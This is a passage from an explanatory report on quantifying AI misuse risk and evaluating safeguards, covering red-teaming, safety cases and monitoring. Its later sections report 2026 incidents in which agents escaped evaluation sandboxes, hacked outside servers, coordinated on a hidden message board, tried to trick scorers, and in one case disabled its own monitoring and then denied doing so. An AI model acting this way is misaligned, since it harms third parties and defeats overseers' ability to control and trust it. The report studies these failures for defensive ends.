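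Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures also leave out how defenders would respond, and the "current" AI in them is now a year old. The results are more useful for identifying which parts of an attack to study, such as breaking in and running malicious code on the victim's computers, where AI seemed to help more than at most other stages.

### Relying on experts

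Nuclear regulators also use expert elicitation, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this as a precedent for using it on AI. But reactor specialists can check their judgement against failure records, and AI specialists have few such records. The forecasts for the novice biology trial, for example, were far too high.

Suitable experts are also hard to find, because they need to understand both AI and the threat. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Their one scenario had ten factors and up to five levels of AI ability for each, so an expert could have to make up to 50 judgements and then reconsider them. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

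Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were less certain, as they arguably should have been. They correlated the width of each expert's range with how far that expert's best guess was from the average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted for disagreement. The check can't show who was right, since the whole group might be wrong.

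When estimates differ this much, a single one can largely determine the average. Suppose eight experts put the annual harm at $50 million and the ninth puts it at $1 billion. The average is $156 million, and the ninth expert accounts for 71% of it. The human estimates for the ransomware scenario were similarly skewed, with the mean above the range that contained the middle half of the results. A decision-maker should therefore see the individual estimates and the reasons behind them as well as the average.

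AI estimators cost far less than human ones. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop wanted to know whether AI estimators could replace people, but also had doubts. Using an AI system to judge the danger of similar systems is partly circular, especially if the system can recognise an evaluation. Five characters played by one model also share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. For now, AI estimators are a reasonable way to decide which questions to put to experts.

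### When the errors line up

Suppose each of the four factors in the ransomware example could be half or double its estimate. If all four are too high or all four too low, the product is wrong by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The true figure could then be as little as $4.5 million or as much as $1.15 billion, compared with the estimate of $72 million.

Independent errors would usually partly cancel. If each factor has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its estimate, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of four of its estimate, or between $18 million and $288 million. If the errors all move together, the 90% range is the full factor of 16 in either direction. The chance that harm exceeds $500 million is about 1% if the errors are independent and 12.5% if they move together.

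Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their variables are independent, which they think is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Murray's team partly addresses this by asking experts how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed if the previous one did. This doesn't account for changes in the number of attackers, which will presumably rise if more attacks succeed.

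Ignoring the link between the number of attempts and their success rate can lower the estimated average as well as narrow the range. Suppose AI is equally likely to be a weak or a strong aid to criminals. If it is weak, there will be 180 attempts a year and 2% will succeed, which is 3.6 successes. If it is strong, there will be 540 attempts and 6% will succeed, which is 32.4 successes. The correct average is therefore 18 successes a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 360, by the average success rate, 4%, gives only 14.4.

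Modelling every link between factors takes a lot of work. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five factors have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Someone has to estimate the link in each pair, usually without data, so many of the workshop's participants preferred simple models to detailed ones.

If testers failed to get a model's best performance, or the model deliberately underperformed, its score would be too low, and so would every estimate based on it, in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other number in the calculation once analysts include it.

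### Starting from the threshold or from the system

Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed a different model, which they compare with the scenario method in their workshop paper. The model estimates the probability that AI-enabled hacking crosses a limit at which someone must act, for instance by pausing a release. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Murray's team also uses such networks to combine its numbers, but they mostly represent the stages of one attack, while Jackson's network represents the wider situation, including defences.

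Here is a small invented network. The outcome is an AI-enabled attack that causes intolerable damage within a year, and its probability depends on the model's hacking ability and the state of defences:

| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hacking ability | 2% | 10% |
| Weak hacking ability | 0.2% | 1% |

Suppose regulators think there is a 40% chance that the model's ability is strong and a 50% chance that defences are strong. The probability of the attack is then 2.8%. Now the model passes a hacking test that 90% of strong models and 20% of weak ones pass. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of strong ability rises to 75%, and the probability of the attack rises to 4.7%. If the regulators have agreed to act at 4%, they must now act. Ensuring that defences were strong would lower the probability of the attack to 1.6%.

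A network like this handles evidence and defences well, but its tables grow quickly. An effect with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Its arrows also can't form a loop, whereas attackers adopt AI, defenders respond, and attackers change their methods, much as terrorists can adapt to the measures in a bioterrorism assessment. Analysts can represent this by drawing a copy of the network for each month, with January's attacks affecting February's defences. But each copy adds numbers that nobody has measured, so it may work better to update a simple network often.

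Jackson's network and the scenario method both depend on someone having thought of the danger. Wisakanto and colleagues instead start by searching for hazards. Assessors examine four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge, what its tools and access allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what could go wrong if the system performed well and if it performed badly. They then trace causes forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. For example, a model with access to a hospital's records could skilfully steal them or alter them by mistake, and a list of known attacks might include only the theft.

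Assessors place each danger in bands for likelihood and severity, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. For likelihood, Murray and colleagues report, Wisakanto's team suggests a short formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 90%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.09%, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Bands avoid false precision but hide changes within a band. A safeguard that halved this risk would leave it in the same band, while a slightly higher estimate would move it into the next one.

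This search covers more possibilities than nine hand-picked scenarios, although Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. An assessor could use it to find dangers and then model the worst in detail, but the list of dangers might still be incomplete.

### Checking a model without a disaster

An insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check models of catastrophic AI risks this way, because the events have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them.

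Estimates for ordinary cybercrime can be partly checked against recorded attacks and losses. One scenario implies that when AI can solve every BountyBench task, each ransomware group will launch many more attacks that both lock and steal files. Murray and colleagues think security companies would notice an increase that large. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and annual losses barely change, the model is probably wrong. But AI and crime are both changing, so a rise in attacks would not prove that AI caused it. Estimates of the damage from attacks also vary widely between sources. To test individual links in the chain, Murray and colleagues would like to register predictions before trials that compare people with and without AI.

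When there are no observed outcomes to check an estimate against, analysts can still test how sensitive the estimate is to each input. If an input could be far wrong without changing the decision, they don't need to refine it. They can also build several models on different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and see whether the results agree.

Defenders of risk models reply that building one is useful even when its numbers are weak. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, whereas a word like "significant" can hide the disagreement. The Reactor Safety Study's discovery of the two dangerous valves also supports the defenders' case.

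In a model that multiplies its factors, a measure that halves attackers' chance of success halves the harm, whether the true total is $4.5 million or $1.15 billion. An analyst who doesn't know the total can therefore still compare that measure with one that deters a tenth of the attackers, as long as attackers don't respond by trying more often. Such comparisons are a good reason to build risk models and publish their inputs, but they don't show whether the total is too high.

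### Capability thresholds and harm thresholds

A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Most AI companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, such as a model giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. A harm threshold instead sets a limit on the damage or its probability, so it requires different evidence.

A company can apply a capability threshold with just a test and a rule for reading the result, without knowing how many people would misuse the model. But nobody can say whether the threshold is too high or too low unless someone has estimated the harm that would follow from the capability. Jackson and colleagues add that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

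A harm threshold needs an estimate of the whole chain of events leading to harm. Murray and colleagues cite an example from aviation that specifies both an outcome and how often it may occur. Since 1988, American guidance has required that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

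As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess such risks, set their own thresholds and publish how they will respond. The law gives no figure for the probability of such an event, so two companies could reach the same estimate and draw opposite conclusions.

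The $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so smaller attacks that add up to $1 billion over a year would not meet the definition. The $72 million in the ransomware example is a yearly total and does not show how likely one huge attack is. If one success in 1,000 caused $1 billion in damage, 14.4 successes a year would mean about a 1.4% chance of such an attack each year, compared with 0.4% without AI. Including these attacks would raise the average harm per success only from $5 million to about $6 million, so an expert estimating the average might well overlook them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates rare extreme losses and recommend modelling them separately. Their method also counts only financial losses, so a model like theirs can't be used to estimate whether an attack on a water plant would kill more than 50 people.

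Regulators can use a risk model to derive a capability threshold from a harm threshold. Suppose a government will accept up to $100 million a year in expected ransomware damage. The model predicts $72 million with AI that can solve the third of five benchmark tasks and $130 million with AI that can solve the fourth. Solving the fourth task becomes the capability threshold, and companies need only test whether their AI can do it.

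Whether the government acts depends on how it treats uncertainty. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of four, keeping the upper end of the range below $100 million means acting once the central estimate reaches $25 million. The baseline without AI is already $20 million, so almost any useful AI would cross that threshold. The government would then have to tolerate more risk, restrict nearly all useful AI or pay for better evidence. A model of a few scenarios also gives only a lower bound on total harm, which may be enough to show that the risk is too high but not that it is acceptable.

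All these estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them, and suggest adding the probability that attackers do so as another factor. That probability should multiply only the harm that AI adds. If attackers in the ransomware example had a 25% chance of getting around the safeguards, the expected harm would be $20 million plus 25% of the $52 million that AI adds, or $33 million. Tests of the model's abilities can't establish this probability, because it depends on the safeguards.

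## How can one tell whether a safety measure works?

The 25% chance that attackers get around a model's safeguards is a made-up figure. Finding a real one requires attacking the safeguards and recording how much effort it takes to get around them. The result depends on who is attacking, what they want and how long they keep trying, so saying only that a measure "works" means little.

### Efficacy

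The efficacy of a safety measure is the share of a risk that it removes:

efficacy = 1 − (risk with the measure / risk without it)

In the ransomware example, the safeguards cut the harm that AI adds from $52 million a year to $13 million, an efficacy of 75%. That figure applies to ransomware groups. The same safeguards would have zero efficacy against a foreign intelligence service that gets past them every time.

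The effort behind the attack matters too. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how long they keep its technicians out. A safe rated TL-15 withstands 15 minutes of working time with ordinary hand and power tools. Such a safe isn't burglar-proof, but its owner can compare 15 minutes with the time guards need to arrive.

AI safeguards can weaken much faster than physical ones such as a safe's steel door, because thousands of users look for jailbreaks and share the ones they find. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to answer when it should refuse. Because safeguards can weaken this quickly, any figure for how well one works should include the date of the test.

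There is currently no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against the biological misuse of AI work. A filter that blocks every question about biology stops all the harmful ones, but it is useless to biologists. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, recommends that companies also publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, since some customers may get weaker safeguards than others.

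### From a threat to evidence

AISI has published a procedure for this, which the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises in five steps. The right-hand column applies them to an invented case:

| Step | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Says what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and under what assumptions | A novice with a month to spare must not get useful help with making a virus |
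| Plan | Lists the safeguards | Filters, identity checks, daily repairs |
| Evidence | Tests the safeguards and documents the results | Hired attackers spend 500 hours trying to get help |
| Reassessment | Plans regular repeat tests | New attackers every month, and again after any major change |
| Decision | Argues that the evidence and the plan are enough | A written justification, which outsiders review |

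A safeguard requirement turns a rule for users into a duty on the developer. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyber attacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyber attacks". Testers can check only the second version. AISI's plan distinguishes safeguards that stop a person with access from getting harmful help, safeguards that keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance that keeps both effective. It leaves out protection against theft of the model, although theft would make all of these measures irrelevant.

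The steps don't specify how much efficacy is enough. The AI Security Institute's later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, treats this as the main difficulty, because developers need to know which measurements of a safeguard correspond to which level of risk.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers draw 300 dangerous requests at random from a large collection, and a filter stops them all. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the filter misses less than about 1% of such requests. For n trials without a failure, the upper bound is

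1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a filter misses none of 300 test requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1%. A single miss would raise that bound to 1.6%. Showing that the filter misses fewer than one request in a million would take about three million trials without a miss.

The calculation assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the collection, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in 1,000 gets through, a test of 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing the problem. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding a wording that works and can then reuse it, which raises the filter's failure rate for that attacker from 0.1% to nearly 100%. Random tests are still useful for finding careless gaps and for measuring how often a filter blocks harmless requests. Measuring resistance to attack requires a different test, in which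 skilled people search for a way through and the testers record how long they take.

Companies usually put several safeguards in a row, a practice engineers call defence in depth. If two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, 0.25% of dangerous requests get past both. But if a fifth of each filter's misses have a shared cause, such as a language that neither handles well, 1% get past both for that reason. The remaining misses overlap by chance about 0.16% of the time, so the total is about 1.2%, nearly five times the rate for independent misses. A third filter of the same kind would cut the rate to 0.0125% if all misses were independent, but only to about 1% with the shared cause.

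This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safety measures at once, like the diesel generator that two reactors shared in Rasmussen's study. Testing each filter separately can't reveal it, because each would still stop 95% of dangerous requests. Testers can instead send the requests that got past one filter to the other. If each filter misses 500 out of 10,000 dangerous requests and the misses are independent, about 25 of the first filter's 500 misses should also get past the second. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, about 116 will.

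### Arguing that a system is safe

A test result is a reason to release a system only when combined with an argument about what the result means. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. For a ferry, the claim might be that everyone can get off within 30 minutes, and the evidence might be a timed drill that took 24. The reasoning might be, for example, that the people in the drill were as old and as numerous as ordinary passengers. If only the ferry's fit young crew took part, the case would fail because an accurate drill time would not show how long ordinary passengers need.

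Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, but a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer that writes its safety case after deciding to release a model could make the same mistake.

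### An example for AI misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) is the fullest public attempt at a safety case for AI safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to defend the claim that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold. The attackers considered are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

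The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and filters the requests and the answers. It checks users' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and fixes known vulnerabilities every 24 hours.

Developers can test a safeguard by measuring how much effort it takes to get around it. Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests like those a real attacker would need answered. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, then tries to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each member's results form a curve showing how many requests that person has fulfilled after a given amount of time. One member might need 20 hours for the first request and only 5 more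 for the next nine, after finding a trick that works repeatedly. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the time the red team spent.

Real bans would keep interrupting the testers, so Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds a penalty to that tester's time. The size of the penalty comes from a second red team, which tries to get new accounts past the identity checks.

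The red team should be at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. Its members are therefore allowed to use anything a novice could find or buy, and to start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. They earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer to see the model released. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues.

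**Converting effort into risk.** The uplift model compares the expected harm with and without the assistant. It multiplies the number of attempts a year, a, by the damage from each success, D, and by the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards delay the attacker, and one equation expresses the delay:

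p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A novice who needs answers to r requests and can use Q answers a day needs r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those r answers past the safeguards, taken from the red team's curves. For example, a novice who can use two answers a day needs 30 days for 60 answers. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as on day 30 without safeguards.

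The next table continues this example with invented figures. There are 20 attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and every day of useful work costs two more days of evading safeguards:

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance without AI | With unprotected AI | With safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.5% |
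| 6 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.16% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 32 | 440 | 60 |

Unprotected AI adds 408 expected deaths a year and safeguarded AI adds 28, so the safeguards have an efficacy of 93%. They work by using up novices' time. A novice who will spend only a month gets ten days of useful work done, which is too little to succeed. But the largest share of the 380 expected deaths avoided, 170, comes from the 10% of novices who will spend six months, because unprotected AI helps them most.

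Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. One is that AI changes the time an attempt takes but not the number of attempts. If the assistant's reputation doubled the attempts in the table from 20 to 40, safeguarded AI would add 88 deaths instead of 28. The model also treats attempts as independent, but a jailbreak that one person publishes helps others.

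**Triggering a response.** The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. Red-teaming then continues while the assistant is in use, perhaps through public rewards for reporting jailbreaks. If the developer forecasts that the risk will rise above the threshold, it acts before that happens, and has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To see whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Attackers already at work keep their progress and then advance at the faster, unprotected rate. With the example values, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, which left two months to spare. The delay exists because a novice takes a long time to cause this kind of harm.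 The method doesn't suit dangers that need only a few requests or a few days, as some hacking attacks might, and Clymer and colleagues leave those as an open question. The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer cautiously expects to need.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Choosing cautious values for the parameters helps, but too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. When there are many routes to harm, it's also hard to write a set of requests that represents them all.

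The full case relies on expert judgement at about half a dozen points, including the choice of requests and the numbers in the uplift model. Those experts may be as far off as the ones who predicted the results of Hong's trial with novices. Some of the evidence is also out of date. One reason given in the case for expecting the assistant to behave in use as it did in tests is that the models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Some newer models recognise many tests, so a developer could not reuse that argument today without new evidence. Readers can easily find this weak point because the case states the argument openly, and that is the best reason to write a safety case. A later section covers safety cases that developers update while a system is in use.

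### Tests without warning

A red-team exercise that everyone expects can test equipment well, but it tests staff less well because they may be unusually alert that day. Governments have therefore sometimes tested security measures without telling the people who operate them.

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a failure rate of 96%, and allowing for the small number of tests, the true rate would probably be at least 88%. Most passengers carry nothing dangerous, so years of ordinary operation had given little sign of the problem. John Roth, the department's inspector general, later told Congress that auditors without special training had done his office's covert testing, with consistent results across eight airports.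 A skilled attacker would presumably have done at least as well.

The Homeland Security secretary reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints. The agency retrained its screeners and stopped sending unvetted passengers through faster lanes. When the inspector general's office tested again in 2017, ABC News reported that screeners still missed around 80%. Screening probably improved, but the two sets of tests used different testers and objects, so they are a weak basis for measuring the improvement.

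Covert tests can also check whether a regulator verifies who it is licensing. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, invented a company and obtained a licence for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days, without a visit from the commission. The commission then told its staff to visit or meet unknown applicants before licensing them. In a 2016 repeat of the test, regulators refused two of three fake companies and licensed the third. Identity checks for AI users could be tested the same way, and an outsider could do it cheaply.

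A test can make a safety measure look better than it is if the people being tested know the date. Between 1991 and 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staged 81 mock attacks on nuclear plants and found serious weaknesses in almost half, although the plants had months of notice. Congress's audit office criticized the exercises in 2003 because plants had added extra guards for them and the mock attackers lacked training and realistic weapons. The NRC has since used a trained attacking force and planned for a stronger enemy, and a 2005 law requires an exercise at each plant at least every three years. Plants still get notice, partly because armed guards might shoot a mock attacker in an unannounced exercise.

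Defenders may also learn what the test contains. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen simulations of a mock attack before it took place. The inspector general called the results tainted and unreliable. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences and reached the wall of the building where it stores highly enriched uranium. Cameras were out of order and guards were used to false alarms, and the company that supplied the guards later lost its contract.

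### Containment in July 2026

AI companies' safety measures got an unplanned test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running hacking evaluations on several models inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a program's actions away from the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out onto the internet through the company's research systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers.

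Later that month Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in six runs had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The companies had relied on measures that turned out to be weak or missing:

| Measure | What people assumed | What happened |
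|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes | Isolation would hold, because OpenAI had tested it | Agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get out |
| Isolation in Anthropic's tests | A partner's test environment had no internet access | The connection was open because of a misunderstanding |
| Separation between OpenAI's agents | Agents on different tasks could not communicate | Agents improvised a shared message board |
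| Staff response at OpenAI | People would recognise and report warning signs | Early signs did not reach the people leading the response |

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents under unusual pressure attacked it. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents most responsible for the attack also did an extremely large amount of reasoning. A test of containment should therefore include impossible tasks and give agents a great deal of time, since an agent has little reason to look for a way out when its task is easy.

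Anthropic's failure was simpler, and an inspection would have revealed it. Its prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. When the models reached real companies, they mostly assumed the companies were part of the exercise. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Its newest model stopped after concluding that a target was real, but three incidents under different conditions can't show that newer models are safer.

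Both companies had also switched off safeguards, as testers usually do in a capability evaluation. That one decision can remove several layers of protection and leave only containment. OpenAI later found that with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get, the model's tendency to compromise systems during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold.

AISI's test, described earlier, relied on instructions more than on isolation, because it deliberately gave agents internet access. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the 19 unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, and that investigators found no harm from them. Because some safeguards were off, the rate is weak evidence about ordinary products, but it is far too high for an instruction to be the only boundary.

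### How long detection took

An OpenAI agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the holes and rebuilt the affected service by 8 July. Agents set up a new message board the same day. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to a full investigation on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and 68 days after the first message. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

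In Clymer and colleagues' illustration, a developer that took 68 days to notice a universal jailbreak and another month to respond would have been about a week too late. They were describing a different danger, but the comparison shows why a safety case should include detection time as well as the time allowed for a response.

Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only on 24 July, a day after it started looking. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. So neither the tester's monitoring nor the victims' defences would necessarily have revealed them. Occasional sampling would probably have missed them too, because a reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

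Automated monitors can check every run, but they also need to avoid flagging harmless ones. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, reviewing all of Anthropic's runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms and at most six real ones. Staff who see that many false alarms will start to ignore alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did. A developer should therefore report how many alarms its staff handle and what they do with them, as well as the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches.

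OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, and plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors should do well on that case. Testing them on cases that did not guide their design would be more useful.

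A company could adapt the airport tests by having a red team plant harmless imitations of misbehaviour in its AI runs, without warning the staff on duty, and measuring how long the staff take to stop the affected run.

### What outside reviewers found

The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. Most often, the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents tried to hide cheating from the scorer, but the reviewers rarely found signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

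The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June and the agents' later access to OpenAI's own systems. The review is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but the public has mainly OpenAI's word that the repaired measures work. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

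A separate pilot review did examine safeguards. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI, with access to its internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. Because the flaws might have stayed hidden without such access, these reviews are worth repeating, with a second visit to test the fixes.

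*DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt, describes two cases disclosed by OpenAI in which agents interfered with monitoring in October. One agent, instructed not to send messages on a workplace chat service, took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed the monitoring of its own activity while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not done so. OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation and was still trying to find out whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight.

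Whether a model disables a monitor on purpose or by accident matters for correcting the model, but the monitor fails either way. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody outside the developer is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. That was a fair assumption for a chatbot that only answers questions. For an agent that edits a company's software, a safety case also has to show that the agent can't change the safeguards, on purpose or by accident.

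Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has fallen behind the abilities of AI systems, and that people can't contain what they can't see. The long delays of 2026 support her, although most occurred where monitoring was missing or people misjudged a warning. Those problems are easier to correct than a monitor that can't recognise the danger. Nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI companies' agents escaped from a test, made up results or did something their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic found its three incidents only after deciding to search, so a count like METR's is a minimum, and a company with no reported incidents may not have looked.

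## Which assumptions fail when a system can change itself?

The two OpenAI agents that interfered with monitoring in October 2026 changed the software around them during ordinary jobs. Other agents change themselves because their developers want them to keep what they learn from one task so they can do better on the next. Either kind of change can make a test result outdated. How soon anyone would notice the change, and whether anyone could reverse it, depends on which part of the system changed.

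### Where a change can land

Many agents keep notes on past work, and their software adds the most relevant ones to the model's input for each new task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use ReasoningBank, a 2025 system that turns finished tasks into short lessons and retrieves a few at a time.

An agent can also write its own instructions and tools. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to control robots and saved whatever worked in a library of code and notes. On about half of a set of 105 simulated tasks, three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reused 202 saved tools 660 times.

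The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, rewrites its own program. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use it as an example of a system that judges each new version by running tests. Absolute Zero, also from 2025, instead changes a model's weights by having the model set itself coding problems, try to solve them and train on the results.

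Agents can also build other models. In part of the SEAR work, Claude Opus 5 collected demonstrations, trained a robot-control model on them, tested the result and decided what to try next. Claude was not building its own successor, but AI companies' agents already do some of that work, which a later section covers.

| What changes | Example | Who would notice | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
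| Memory | ReasoningBank | Anyone who reads the notes | Yes, by deleting the note, though lessons derived from it remain |
| Instructions and tools | SEAR's library | Anyone who compares versions | Yes, but later programs may depend on the tool |
| Code around the model | Darwin Gödel Machine | Testers, if the tests cover the fault | Usually, from a saved copy |
| Weights | Absolute Zero | Only people who test the model again | Yes, if someone kept the old weights |
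| Successor models | The robot model trained by Claude Opus 5 | Whoever tests the new model | Partly, because other models may have learned from its output |

Noticing an error can take longer than the table suggests. *VERSE* (2026) describes an AI system that improved the code around a model. It added a feature to rescue runs that stopped early, but the software rejected the feature's output. The error appeared in 13 of 50 validation runs and 40 of the next 110 training runs before the system found it in the training logs. Wang and colleagues' study of agents that trained robot models found a similar lack of checking. The agent looked at a recording of the model it was training in only 10 of 40 inspected sessions.

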